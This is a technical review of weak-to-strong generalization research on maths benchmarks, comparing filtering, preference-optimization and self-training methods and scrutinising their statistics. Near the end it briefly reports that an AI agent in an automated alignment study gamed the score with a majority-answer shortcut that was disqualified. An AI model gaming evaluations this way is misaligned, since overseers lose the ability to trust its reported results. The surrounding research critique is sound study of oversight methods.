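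A third possibility is that the model had already been fine-tuned on some of the preferred solutions. Pang and colleagues saw preferred solutions lose probability fastest after such fine-tuning. On MATH, the mixed model had trained directly on some of the weak model's solutions, which could return as preferred solutions in the second stage. This was less likely on GSM8K, because the second round had replaced the weak model's solutions with new ones. The effect on accuracy may be small, though, since plain DPO scored only 1.5 points lower from such a starting point in their experiments.

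Running DPO with a supervised term on the same MATH pairs, and plain DPO on MATH pairs sorted using gold answers, would separate the main explanations. Yang and colleagues do not report either run.

### Pairs from the strong model alone

Yang and colleagues tested whether the pairs need weak solutions, since the mixed model's vote already decides which answer is correct. On GSM8K, with Llama2-7b as the original supervisor, they took both members of each pair from the mixed model's own samples, one with the majority answer and one without it. After DPO on these pairs, accuracy fell from 62.62% to 62.40%, a loss of three questions. DPO on pairs that included weak solutions had gained 47 questions.

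They argue that such pairs teach the model little, because the pairs only rank a frequent answer above a less frequent one and the model already favours the frequent answer.

That explanation can't be true of voting in general, because a vote often beats a single answer by a wide margin. Before any training, Pang and colleagues' model scored 55.6% with one answer per question and 70.7% with a vote over 32 samples. A model that learned to give the majority answer every time would close this gap. The explanation is more plausible for questions that pass the threshold. When at least six of ten samples agree, the model's most probable solution usually ends in the same answer, so training towards it changes little. The scheme drops most of the questions on which a vote would overturn the single answer, because their confidence is too low.

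The two training sets also cover different questions and probably differ in size. A pair from the mixed model alone needs at least one sample that differs from the majority answer, so a unanimous vote never produces a pair. With weak solutions, a unanimous vote produces a pair whenever the weak model's answer differs. The pairs lost without weak solutions are likely to be among the most reliable, since all ten samples agreed on the preferred answer.

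Another reading is that the weak solutions help through their style. Unlike the own-solutions model, the mixed model learned to write partly like the weak model. Pairs that mostly reject weak solutions would push it back towards its own way of writing, whether or not it learned anything about particular mistakes. The gains fit this reading, since they were largest with Gemma-2b, where the mixed model trailed the own-solutions model most, and smallest with Mistral-7b, where it did not trail at all. But the lowest-scoring models also had the most room to improve, which would produce the same pattern. An experiment could test the style explanation by rejecting correct weak solutions in favour of correct solutions from the strong model and measuring how much of the gain remains.

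The result comes from a single run with one weak model, one dataset and only DPO, so it is weak evidence that a model cannot learn from pairs it made entirely by itself. Self-Consistency Preference Optimization reports gains from such pairs with another method.

### Above the ceiling on the hardest problems

MATH sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty. Yang and colleagues report that on levels 4 and 5, the models after ORPO beat the strong ceiling, which is the score of the gold-trained model. They take this as support for learning from incorrect solutions. Across all levels, the same models scored between 15% and 17%, below the ceiling of 17.8%, so they must have done worse than the gold-trained model on levels 1 to 3 combined.

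The test set has 128 problems at level 4 and 134 at level 5, which makes each question worth almost 0.8 percentage points at either level. Models with an overall accuracy around 16% solve few of the hardest problems, so a handful of lucky answers could put one model ahead of another.

The comparison also favours the weak-to-strong model because the gold-trained model had only ordinary fine-tuning, with no wrong solutions to contrast with the right ones. If the gold-trained model had also trained on pairs, sorted by gold answers, it might have scored higher at every level.

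The easiest problems are a clearer example of a strong model outperforming its supervisor. Llama2-7b solved 7% of the level 1 problems, or three out of 43. After training under the smaller model's supervision, Llama2-70b solved more than 30% of them, or at least 13.

### The olympiad test

The OlympicArena experiment is closer to the situation that motivates this research because the weak model, Llama3-8b-instruct, had no fine-tuning on gold solutions to the task, and the training questions came without answers. Yang and colleagues left out programming questions and others that need test cases or an expert to grade them. Without gold solutions for training, they could not measure a strong ceiling or calculate the performance gap recovered, so they report only scores on 313 test questions.

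After the first stage, the mixed model scored 11.82% (37 correct answers), the same as its supervisor. After the second stage, Llama3-70b scored 15.65% (49 correct), compared with 12.46% (39 correct) for full weak fine-tuning.

The lead of 3.19 points over full weak fine-tuning is therefore ten questions. The lead over the best first-stage model, which trained only on the weak model's solutions and scored 13.10%, is eight. If the two models' results were independent, the standard error of the difference between them would be about nine questions. The models took the same test, so the true figure is probably smaller, but calculating it would require their answers to each question. Yang and colleagues report one run for each setting, and a ten-question lead from a single run is not enough to establish that the improvement is real. It may be, and that would be notable because the pseudo-labels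 came from a model that was right on about one test question in eight.

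## What happens to the hard questions that filtering removes?

Filtering for correct answers tends to favour easy questions, because those are the ones a weak model gets right. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, measured this side effect and designed a two-stage scheme to counter it. They used the same GSM8K and MATH training questions as Yang and colleagues. Llama 3 8B Instruct supervised Llama 3 70B, and DeepSeek 7B Chat supervised DeepSeek 67B. Both weak models were already chat models, so Shi and colleagues did not fine-tune them on gold solutions first.

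Their filter uses only the weak model, which samples ten solutions to each question. The question stays if the model's confidence reaches a threshold. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, had already found that filtering out uncertain weak labels gave better results than training on all the weak labels.

### Stricter filters keep easier questions

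Raising the threshold made the labels more accurate but left an easier set of questions. Average difficulty on MATH's five-level scale fell from 3.48 before filtering to 2.66 under the strictest filter. The mix of topics also narrowed, with Counting and Probability falling from 10.79% of the questions to 4.31%.

A rough calculation shows how quickly a stricter filter removes hard questions. Suppose the weak model answers each question ten times, and is right in 95% of its samples on an easy question and 50% on a hard one. If 70% of the samples must agree, nearly all the easy questions survive with the correct answer, as do about 17% of the hard ones. If all ten must agree, only 60% of the easy questions and 0.1% of the hard ones do.

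The table gives the strong model's accuracy on 500 MATH test questions, in percent, after training on the weak solutions that passed each threshold.

| Threshold | Llama 3 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 27.2 | 16.8 |
| 30% | 27.2 | 21.2 |
| 40% | 29.8 | 19.6 |
| 50% | 30.0 | 17.6 |
| 60% | 31.4 | 15.8 |
| 70% | 34.4 | 16.4 |
| 80% | 33.2 | 15.0 |
| 90% | 32.6 | 12.0 |
| 100% | 22.6 | not reported |

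With the strictest filter, Llama 3 70B scored below its supervisor's 23.8%. Llama 3 did best at a threshold of 70%, but at that threshold DeepSeek did slightly worse than with no filter. DeepSeek's weak model solves only 11.4% of the test questions, so it is probably confident about very few, and a strict filter would leave little to train on.

Shi and colleagues attribute the drop at high thresholds to the loss of difficult and varied questions, but a stricter filter also leaves less data. They neither report how many questions remain nor train on a random subset of the same size, so their results can't separate the two effects.

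A chess puzzle experiment in *Trust Functions* comes closer to separating them, because every filter kept the same number of examples. The main filter was a small network that predicted from the weak model's internal activations whether a label was correct. It also favoured easier puzzles. The control was a random training set with the same mix of difficulty but no preference for correct labels. Compared with an ordinary random sample, this easier set raised accuracy by 2.7 points for each of the two smaller strong models and lowered it by 1.0 and 2.2 points for the two larger ones. The filtered set beat the ordinary random sample for all four models, by 3.3 to 8.4 points, so the cleaner labels more than made up for the larger models' losses from easier puzzles.

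Average scores can also hide a lack of improvement on hard questions. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models only on easy chess puzzles, the models' average score rose on the whole test set but not on the hardest puzzles. Shi and colleagues do not break down their test scores by difficulty, so it is unclear whether filtering has the same effect on maths problems.

### Giving the discarded questions to the strong model

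Their remedy rests on the idea that the strong model can answer some of the questions that the weak model could not. The full procedure is:

1. Sample ten solutions to every question from the weak model and keep the questions on which its confidence reaches the first threshold.
2. Fine-tune the strong model on the weak model's solutions to these questions.
3. Have the fine-tuned strong model answer each discarded question several times. Keep the questions on which its own confidence reaches a second threshold, with its majority answer as the pseudo-label.
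4. Combine the weak model's confident solutions with the strong model's, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the original strong model on both.

The model from step 2 only writes answers for step 4. The scheme uses ordinary fine-tuning on solutions presumed correct, without contrastive pairs or preference optimization. This is the main difference from the second stage of Yang and colleagues' scheme, though both rely on the strong model's confidence.

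In theoretical terms, the first filter helps with pseudo-label correction (overcoming the weak model's mistakes), while returning discarded questions helps with coverage expansion (doing well where the weak model was unsure). But the second filter has the same bias as the first. Questions on which neither model is confident never return, and those are likely to be the hardest. Shi and colleagues describe the refined MATH data as close to the original, but in their chart its average difficulty is no more than about 3.2, below the original's 3.48.

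### Most of the gain comes before the relabelling

The table gives the best test accuracy at each stage, in percent.

| Models and task | Weak floor | Full weak fine-tuning | First stage | Second stage | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 74.80 | 75.20 | 80.28 | 81.50 | 80.36 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 23.8 | 27.2 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 48.36 | 62.39 | 71.11 | 72.94 | 75.66 |
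| DeepSeek, MATH | 11.4 | 16.8 | 21.2 | 21.8 | 19.6 |

The paper's text gives 18.2% for full weak fine-tuning of Llama 3 on MATH. This must be an error, because a score below the weak floor of 23.8% would make the PGR negative. The detailed results list 27.2%, which matches the stated PGR: (27.2 − 23.8) / (33.2 − 23.8) = 36.17%. The whole scheme therefore gained 8 points over full weak fine-tuning on this task, rather than the 17 implied by the text.

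The first filter accounts for most of the improvement in every row. Bringing back the discarded questions added 16 and 24 correct answers in the two GSM8K rows, out of 1,319 test questions, and four and three in the two MATH rows, out of 500. Llama 3's 81.50% came from a run with a looser first threshold, whose first stage had scored 80.07%, and not from the model that scored 80.28%.

Shi and colleagues state that the second stage improves performance at all filtering thresholds. Their detailed results support this only for Llama 3 on GSM8K, where all 16 combinations of thresholds beat the first-stage model. For DeepSeek, 12 of 16 combinations did on GSM8K and 8 of 13 on MATH. For Llama 3 on MATH, only 4 of 15 did, and the second stage lowered accuracy by about one point on average. The weak results on MATH are a problem for the scheme, because the hard questions it is meant to recover should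 matter most there.

DeepSeek's results look better on a larger test. Shi and colleagues tested ten second-stage DeepSeek models on 5,000 MATH questions, and nine scored higher than their first-stage counterparts, by up to 3.7 points. They do not report the larger test for Llama 3, so its poor results on MATH could be partly noise.

The scheme also produced gains on tasks with fixed labels, though smaller ones. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Qwen-14B's accuracy rose from 88.6% with full weak fine-tuning to 89.4% after the first stage and 89.7% after the second.

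### Removing the second filter, adding a round and leaving out the steps

The second filter seems necessary. When Shi and colleagues returned all of the discarded questions with the strong model's answers, confident or not, Llama 3's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1.2 points at three of the four first-stage thresholds and stayed the same at the other. With the filter set to the best of four second thresholds, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.9 points. Choosing the best of four runs favours the filter, but the average of the four filtered runs also beat the single unfiltered run at every first-stage threshold, by 0.6 to 2.2 points.

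An extra round of training helped less. Shi and colleagues had the second-stage DeepSeek model answer the questions still missing from the training data, then trained again with three different thresholds per dataset. The best runs raised accuracy from 72.94% to 73.77% on GSM8K (11 more correct answers) and from 21.8% to 22.4% on MATH (3 more). The other four runs did no better than the second stage. GSM8K did best with the strictest threshold tried and MATH with the loosest, so the best threshold for one dataset gives little guidance on what to use for another.

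In another experiment, Shi and colleagues removed the reasoning and kept only the final answers, using full weak fine-tuning without either filter. On GSM8K, the weak model scored 14.6%, the strong model trained on its bare answers 13.64%, and a strong model trained on bare gold answers 30.93%. PGR was about −6%, compared with +7% when the solutions included steps. They suggest that written steps let the strong model check intermediate results and learn to break a problem down, whereas from a bare wrong answer it learns only the error. The low score with gold answers also suggests a simpler factor, that even a strong model trained on correct answers struggles to solve a word problem without working it out.

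The difference between the weak and strong models is only about 13 questions, so the result is better evidence of no gain than of harm. The MATH figures are unusable because the table repeats the GSM8K floor and ceiling for MATH, and the stated PGR of −31.8% does not follow from the numbers next to it. The table's caption also names DeepSeek, although the scores for solutions with steps are Llama 3's.

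### What a PGR above 100% means

Three of the four best second-stage models have a PGR above 100%: 120.50% for Llama 3 on GSM8K, 121.28% for Llama 3 on MATH and 126.83% for DeepSeek on MATH. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and the theoretical paper *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) both treat values between 0% and 100% as normal. But the strong ceiling is only one gold-trained model's score, so a PGR of 120% means that another training set produced a better score on that test, not that the model exceeded its own ability by a fifth.

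PGR also depends on the gap between floor and ceiling, which is its denominator. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, that gap is only 5.56 points, so each point of accuracy adds 18 points of PGR. The model beat the ceiling by 1.14 points, or 15 questions. With DeepSeek's gap of 27.3 points on the same test, the same lead would give a PGR of about 104%. A small gap also magnifies random variation. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* reports a spread of 0.9 points in accuracy for one model, which becomes 4.2 points of PGR. Shi and colleagues report no such spreads.

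On MATH, the two leads over the ceiling are 10 and 11 questions out of 500. Treating the scores as independent, which probably overstates the error, gives standard errors of about 15 and 13 questions for these leads and about 20 for the GSM8K lead. None of the three leads is convincing by itself.

These figures are fragile. On the larger MATH test of 5,000 questions, the PGR of DeepSeek's best model fell from 126.83% to 107.24%. Shi and colleagues attribute the lower figures to the weak model, whose score dropped from 11.4% to 9.34%. But using that lower score in the original calculation still gives about 121%, so it explains only about five of the twenty points. The rest comes from the best model's lead over the ceiling, which shrank from 2.2 points to 0.78. The PGR of the best first-stage model fell from 119.51% to 98.52%, just below the ceiling.

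Some of this drop would be expected if the thresholds were fitted to the smaller test. Shi and colleagues tried 20 to 24 settings across both stages for each pair of models and each dataset. They describe no separate validation set, and their headline figures are the highest test scores. If 20 equally good models scored independently near 20% on 500 questions, the best would typically score about three percentage points above the average. Models tested on the same questions vary less than that, but the ceiling they are compared with had only one run. By contrast, Burns and colleagues held out their largest model and about half of their text datasets during development, though they checked their methods against correct labels many times on the rest.

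Averaging over all second-stage settings avoids the bias of reporting only the best one. The average PGR is about 104% for Llama 3 on GSM8K, 86% for Llama 3 on MATH, 84% for DeepSeek on GSM8K and 101% for DeepSeek on MATH. These averages are still slightly too high, because most of the first-stage thresholds carried forward had already done well on the test. Even so, a typical run performed nearly as well as training on gold solutions, a strong result for a method that uses no gold answers in training. The evidence that it beats training on gold solutions is much weaker.

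A student trained on weak labels can in principle beat one trained on gold labels. *Trust Functions* counts this as a win only if a paired statistical test supports it. It measures recovery from the untrained strong model's score rather than the weak model's, with 100% meaning that the student matches the gold-trained one. On general-knowledge questions, three of eight results exceeded 100%, but only one passed the test. On chess, four of eight passed, partly because some of the weak model's "wrong" moves were stronger than the official solution, according to a chess engine. Replacing these moves with the official ones slightly lowered accuracy, but the largest student still beat the one trained on ordinary gold labels, 43.6% to 39.9%, so the choice of puzzles mattered more. Maths problems rarely have a better answer than the gold one, but a well-chosen set of questions or clearer written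 steps could also help a student beat one trained on gold labels.

A developer without gold answers cannot choose thresholds from test scores. With a small set of labelled questions, *Trust Functions* instead selects the loosest threshold that keeps a cautious estimate of the error rate below a target. If *n* labelled examples pass the threshold and a share *r* of them are wrong, the estimate is

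U = r + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

where δ is the accepted chance that the true rate is higher. With 500 examples, 4% of them wrong and δ = 0.05, U is 4% + 5.5% = 9.5%, just within a target of 10%. In the paper's own test with that target, the method kept 16.1% of the weak labels. But this limits only the share of wrong labels. On MATH, Llama 3 did worst at the threshold where its labels were most accurate, and a bound on label errors would have given no warning of it.

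## How much of the gain comes from the weak supervision?

Llama2-70b could already do a good deal of arithmetic, so a rise in its score does not by itself show how much it learned from the weak model. A better test is to compare its final score with its score after little or no weak data. Yang and colleagues report most of the figures for this comparison across several experiments. The table collects their GSM8K runs with Gemma-2b as the weak model.

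| Llama2-70b | Test accuracy (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No examples, prompted to reason step by step | 18.35 | |
| Four random weak solutions in the prompt | 56.48 | +38.13 |
| Fine-tuned on all of its own solutions | 58.61 | +2.13 |
| Fine-tuned on its own solutions that pass the agreement filter | 59.21 | +0.60 |
| Second round of the same | 60.12 | +0.91 |
| Full two-stage scheme with DPO | 64.52 | +4.40 |

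From the first row to the last, accuracy rose by 46 points. Four weak solutions in the prompt account for 83% of that rise, before any training. All the training together added eight points, about half of them from the last step. (That step is not a direct continuation of the one above it, since DPO started from the mixed model at 56.03%.)

The starting score of 18.35% may understate what the model could do. Without examples, a pretrained model has little guidance on how to lay out a solution, so part of the jump to 56.48% probably comes from better formatting. PGR avoids this problem because it measures gains from the weak model's score. By that measure, prompting recovered 67% of the gap and the full scheme recovered 84%.

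### A prompt that nearly matched the whole scheme

With a more carefully selected set of examples, Llama2-70b scored 64.06% without training on a test of 1,319 questions, answering six fewer correctly than under the full scheme. Yang and colleagues then used those examples to generate new solutions, applied the agreement filter and fine-tuned the model once on the solutions that passed. The fine-tuned model scored 64.75%, answering three more questions correctly than under the full scheme.

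It is unclear how much a developer could rely on this, because the paper doesn't explain how the researchers selected the examples. It doesn't give a criterion or the number of sets they tried, or say whether they consulted gold answers or test scores. If they tried twenty sets and kept the one with the best test score, the 64.06% would be partly due to luck and would depend on answers that the setting is supposed to withhold. Even a simple rule such as using only correct solutions needs gold answers, because Gemma-2b is right about a quarter of the time, so four randomly chosen solutions would all be correct only about once in 250 draws.

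The 56.48% also comes from only one random set, so it could be a lucky or unlucky draw. The selected examples show that a prompt alone can bring out nearly as much ability as the two training stages did, but not that anyone could find such a prompt without correct answers.

### Filtering helps weak solutions more than the model's own

The agreement filter looks very effective when the strong model trains on the weak model's solutions. Yang and colleagues also trained the strong model on its own solutions, with and without the filter, which lets us separate the effect of filtering from the effect of who wrote the solutions. The table shows GSM8K accuracy in percent after one round.

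| Weak model | Weak solutions, all | Weak solutions, agreed | Own solutions, all | Own solutions, agreed | Own solutions, selected by gold answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 29.04 | 42.91 | 58.61 | 59.21 | 63.86 |
| Llama2-7b | 42.38 | 53.68 | 59.14 | 61.71 | 64.29 |
| Mistral-7b | 61.33 | 65.96 | 62.32 | 65.43 | 66.64 |

With Gemma-2b, filtering added almost 14 points to training on weak solutions but only 0.6 points, or eight questions, to training on the strong model's own. Switching from weak solutions to the strong model's own, without a filter, added almost 30 points. Of the total gain of 30 points, the switch accounts for between 16 and 30 and the filter for between 1 and 14, depending on which change is made first. Most of the gain therefore comes from having the strong model read four examples and write the training data itself. Much of the filter's benefit for weak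 solutions comes from limiting harm that the strong model's own solutions would not have caused.

Filtering the model's own solutions helped surprisingly little, given that it raised the share with correct answers from roughly 56% to 88%. The likely reason is that Gemma-2b can only confirm answers that it gets right itself, about 1,750 of the 7,000. The strong model was right on roughly 3,950, so the filter discarded more than half of its correct solutions and probably kept the easier ones. Selecting with gold answers kept all the correct solutions and gained 5.25 points. Filtering by agreement achieved 11% of that gain with Gemma-2b, 50% with Llama2-7b and 72% with Mistral-7b.

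With Mistral-7b, however, it made little difference whose solutions the strong model trained on. Mistral-7b's own accuracy is about 60%, close to the strong model's accuracy when prompted. In this case, filtering provided most of the improvement in the first round.

A better weak model also led to a better final model, but the effect was modest. Mistral-7b's accuracy is 34 points higher than Gemma-2b's. Using Mistral-7b instead of Gemma-2b as the weak model raised the strong model's score by 32 points under full weak fine-tuning, but raised the best final score by fewer than eight under the two-stage scheme. Three weak models from different developers are too few to establish how much the final score rises with the weak model's accuracy, but the difference between the two methods is large.

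### Newer models and harder questions

Weak supervision may add even less on newer models. On GSM8K and MATH, prompting already brought out most of Llama3-70b's ability, and fine-tuning sometimes made the model worse. Yang and colleagues, who give no scores, attribute this to unstable training, so a better training setup might have produced some gain.

On the olympiad questions, the two stages raised Llama3-70b's score from 27 correct answers, when prompted with weak examples, to 49. This gain of 22 is about 2.7 standard errors if the two results are independent, which makes it more convincing than the ten-question lead over full weak fine-tuning. But full weak fine-tuning had already raised the score by 12. The weak model was also a finished chat model, so its solutions may have passed on habits from Meta's post-training.

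### Labelling with no supervisor at all

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dispensed with the supervisor. (Wen also co-led the later study of AI agents working on weak-to-strong training.) Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, has a pretrained model label a dataset so that each label is easy to predict from the others. One of their tasks is to judge whether a proposed solution to a GSM8K problem is correct. The method looks for the set of labels with the highest score

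U = α · Σ log P(label *i* | claim *i*, all other labels) − I

where I counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one question as true. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9 given the other three, the sum is −0.42. If the labels follow no pattern and each gets 0.5, it is −2.77. With α at its usual starting value of 50, the first set scores about 118 points higher.

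Trying every combination is impossible, so the search builds up the labels gradually:

1. Give eight examples random labels.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the existing ones.
3. Repair any contradictions, changing older labels if necessary.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls, sometimes keep it anyway, but less often as the search goes on.

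The model then trains on the finished labels. On judging GSM8K solutions, Llama 3.1 8B reached 77.0%, compared with 78.1% after training on gold labels. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the 70B model reached 90.9%, compared with 92.0% for gold labels. If a model can come this close without being given any labels, a good weak-to-strong score on a similar task is poor evidence that the weak labels contributed much.

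The errors in these labels also did less damage than random errors. Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted other label sets until they were equally accurate, and the models did worse with those sets. They suspect that the model's own labels fit its understanding of the task better. This resembles the GSM8K finding that Llama2-70b learned more from its own solutions than from a weaker model's solutions with the same final answers.

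However, judging solutions is easier to set up than writing them, and people still supplied part of the guidance. They wrote the question about whether a claim is true and the rule about contradictions. Without such a rule, the search on a chat-preference task almost always gave every example the same label. Wen and colleagues also used their method to train a Claude 4 Sonnet assistant. On average, it matched an assistant trained with human labels, but it scored lower on maths and coding. They suspect the human labels were better in those subjects.

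### Gains from rewards that contain no information

A training method can also raise scores when its labels are worthless. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied reinforcement learning in which a model samples answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Normally, correct answers are rewarded. The paper tested several other reward rules on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba that scored 49.4% on 500 MATH questions before this training.

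| Which answers earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct ones | 29.1 |
| Those matching the model's majority vote over 64 samples | 27.1 |
| Those matching an incorrect majority answer | 24.1 |
| Half of all answers, at random | 21.4 |

Random rewards produced almost four fifths of the gain from majority-vote rewards, so at most a small part of that gain can come from the votes being right, even though the majority-vote result looks like successful self-training on its own. A single correctly labeled question was also enough for a gain of 26.0 points, much as four examples in a prompt were enough to improve Llama2-70b substantially.

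These results were largely specific to the Qwen family. OLMo2-7B improved clearly only with correct rewards, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct only with informative ones. Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to reason by writing Python code without running it. It did this in 65% of answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Its accuracy was 60.9% on answers with code and 28.0% on answers without it.

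The increase in code use can't explain the whole gain. If accuracy with and without code stayed the same, a rise in code use from 65% to 90% would lift the overall score from 49.4% to 57.6%, about eight of the 21 points gained. The rest must come from higher accuracy with or without code, or from some other change. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how far one training update can shift a probability. They show that it can amplify behaviour the model already tends to produce, even when the reward is random. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing how varied the model's output is, with little use of the reward itself.

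Other researchers suspect that the models had memorized test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to contamination (test material in the training data), and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards activate memorization shortcuts. Results on AIME, an American math competition, are consistent with this. Random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points on the 2024 problems. On the 2025 problems, which appeared after the models' training data ended, rewards other than correct ones changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. These figures are rough because AIME has only 30 problems a year.

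Yang and colleagues used Llama models and different training methods, so this work doesn't show that their gains were unrelated to the weak supervision. It does show that a control with uninformative labels is useful. Their closest equivalent is the run trained on all of the strong model's own solutions, which with Gemma-2b scored within eight questions of the filtered run.

### What pretraining has to supply first

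All of these results depend on ability the model acquired in pretraining. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes a related point about methods such as Internal Coherence Maximization, where it classes the labelling step as unsupervised but the full training pipeline as semi-supervised.

Yao and colleagues tested the role of pretraining by running weak-to-strong training on hundreds of checkpoints (copies of a model saved during pretraining) from two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Early checkpoints failed to beat their weak supervisors, and later ones succeeded after a fairly abrupt transition. Success also correlated with how clearly a model represented concepts as directions in its internal activations, though this doesn't show that one causes the other.

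Their theory gives a possible reason. In a simplified model, the right answer depends on a single direction in a very high-dimensional space, and learning means finding that direction. A random starting point in 10,000 dimensions is typically within about half a degree of a right angle to the target, so it contains almost no information about the target. On the difficult kind of task they analyse, a model starting there fails even with gold labels. Pretraining has to bring it close enough for further training to reach the target. The proof guarantees this only within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the target for three example functions, but in simulations training succeeded from up to about 50 degrees away.

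Inside the region, write *r* for the distance to the target, μ for the strength of the pull towards it and φ for a bound on the weak supervisor's bias. The net pull is at least

μ·*r*² − φ·*r*

which is positive only while *r* is greater than φ/μ. Beyond that point nothing guarantees further progress, and halving the bias would halve the distance at which the guarantee ends.

### What the weak model still provides

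A strong model may still need supervision to indicate which of its abilities to use. Wen and colleagues designed a task to make their method fail. They counted any poem that mentioned the sun as better than one that did not, but asked the model only to judge which poem was better. Its labels were no better than chance, because mentioning the sun was not part of how the model judged poems. A weak model that followed the rule most of the time could presumably have conveyed it to the strong model.

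Repeated relabelling by the strong model could similarly shift the labels away from the original task. EleutherAI had a strong model relabel its training set twice and found no consistent improvement over the first version. It expects that after many rounds the model would settle on whatever distinction is most salient to it, even one unrelated to the original task. School maths is an easier case because a word problem leaves little doubt about what a good answer would be, which may be why four mostly wrong examples were enough.

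The weak model can also contribute mistakes that the strong model would not make. That may be why, in the single comparison described earlier, DPO helped on GSM8K only when the contrastive pairs included weak solutions.

PGR does not show whether a method uses any of this. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's team disqualified the AI agent's shortcut of always choosing the most common answer, but the score alone would not have distinguished it from a legitimate entry. The two-stage scheme still needs a run with no weak model in either stage. In that run, Llama2-70b could start from four human-written examples, filter its own solutions by majority vote and build pairs from its own samples. Yang and colleagues removed the weak solutions only from the second stage, after the weak model had already influenced the first.

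The weak models in the experiment had also trained on thousands of gold solutions. A developer who had those solutions could train the strong model on them directly, so the experiment is useful as an analogy for limited human supervision rather than as a training method for that case.

### The most accurate supervisor is not always the best

If a strong student model learns only part of its weak supervisor's error, the supervisor's accuracy is an incomplete guide to its value. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyzes this for squared error and linear learners, which are far simpler than language models. It splits each supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent, and so inherits, and a part that the student filters out.

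Suppose supervisor A has an inherited error of 1 and a filtered error of 8, while supervisor B has an inherited error of 3 and no filtered error. A's total error is three times B's, but a student trained on A's labels ends up with a smaller error than one trained on B's.

The agreement filter could produce a similar reversal for a different reason. By the earlier formula, if a weak model had 40% accuracy and its wrong answers matched the strong model's 30% of the time, about 74% of the agreed answers would be correct, compared with 88% for the less accurate Gemma-2b. But the 40% model would keep nearly twice as many questions, so Gemma-2b's cleaner set might not train a better strong model. There was no reversal in the GSM8K results, where more accurate weak models always led to more accurate strong ones.

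A developer cannot reliably choose among supervisors using unlabelled data alone. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the questions, the supervisors' answers and the trained students' predictions are all identical, yet a student trained on the first supervisor's labels does worse than that supervisor in one situation and better in the other. Distinguishing the two requires correct answers, but a small number may be enough. In their setting, the number needed to choose among *m* supervisors depends on at most *m* − 1 unresolved directions, however large the student's representation is.

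## Why can a model improve by training on its own answers?

In the second stage of both two-stage schemes, the strong model trains on answers that it chose itself and that nobody checked. The majority answer is already among the model's own samples, so it is not obvious why training on it should raise accuracy. The same question arises in self-training without a weak model, where most of the evidence comes from.

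### Selecting by gold answers or by vote

Two early methods use gold answers to select the training data. In STaR (2022), a model writes solutions, trains on those that reach the gold answer and repeats the process. When it gets a question wrong, it is given the gold answer as a hint and writes a new solution that reaches it. ReST-EM (2023) also alternates between sampling solutions and training on the correct ones. The model can improve under both methods because the gold answers add outside information every round. Yang and colleagues distinguish both methods from weak-to-strong training for that reason.

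Later methods replace the gold answers with a majority vote. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) used voting to get better answers from a model without training it, and suggested that the voted solutions could also serve as training data. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) tried this with ordinary fine-tuning. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (ScPO; Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) turned the votes into contrastive pairs. *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the votes as rewards for reinforcement learning, training the model on the test questions without their answers.

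| Method | What selects the data | Gold answers needed? | Labels fixed or renewed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Match with the gold answer | Yes, also as hints | Fixed, with new solutions each round |
| ReST-EM | Match with the gold answer | Yes | Fixed, with new solutions each round |
| Huang and colleagues | Majority vote over 32 samples | No | Fixed |
| ScPO | Majority vote over 8 samples, with a confidence threshold | Not for training, but for choosing settings and checkpoints | Renewed once, between two rounds |
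| TTRL | Majority vote over 64 samples | No | Renewed at every training step |
| Yang and colleagues | Agreement with the weak model, then the strong model's own vote | Only to train the weak model, on other questions | Renewed between rounds and stages, fixed within them |
| Shi and colleagues | The weak model's confidence, then the strong model's | No | Fixed within each stage |

Huang and colleagues trained PaLM-540B, a Google model, on its own solutions, which they selected by voting. Before training, a single answer was right on 56.5% of GSM8K test questions, and a vote over 32 samples was right on 74.4%. After training, the vote reached 82.1%. Across the tasks tested, the model had in effect learned to do in one attempt what had taken 32, since its single answers came close to the accuracy that voting had given before training, and sometimes passed it.

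They set no confidence threshold and kept every sample that agreed with the majority answer, so questions with higher confidence got more weight. A question with a confidence of 0.9 contributes about 29 solutions, while one with a confidence of 0.25 contributes 8. Wrong majority answers tended to have fewer samples agreeing with them, so they made up a smaller share of the training data than of the questions.

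### ScPO's pairs and the weak-to-strong pairs

ScPO starts from a pretrained model and a set of questions without answers. In each round, it proceeds as follows:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each question.
2. A solution with the most common final answer becomes the preferred one, provided that the model's confidence reaches a threshold (50% in the first round on both maths datasets).
3. A solution with the least common answer becomes the rejected one. To find enough rejected solutions, the model also writes eight more at a higher temperature, which makes the samples more varied.
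4. The model trains on the pairs with the DPO loss plus a supervised term on the preferred solution, the combination that Pang and colleagues had used with gold answers.

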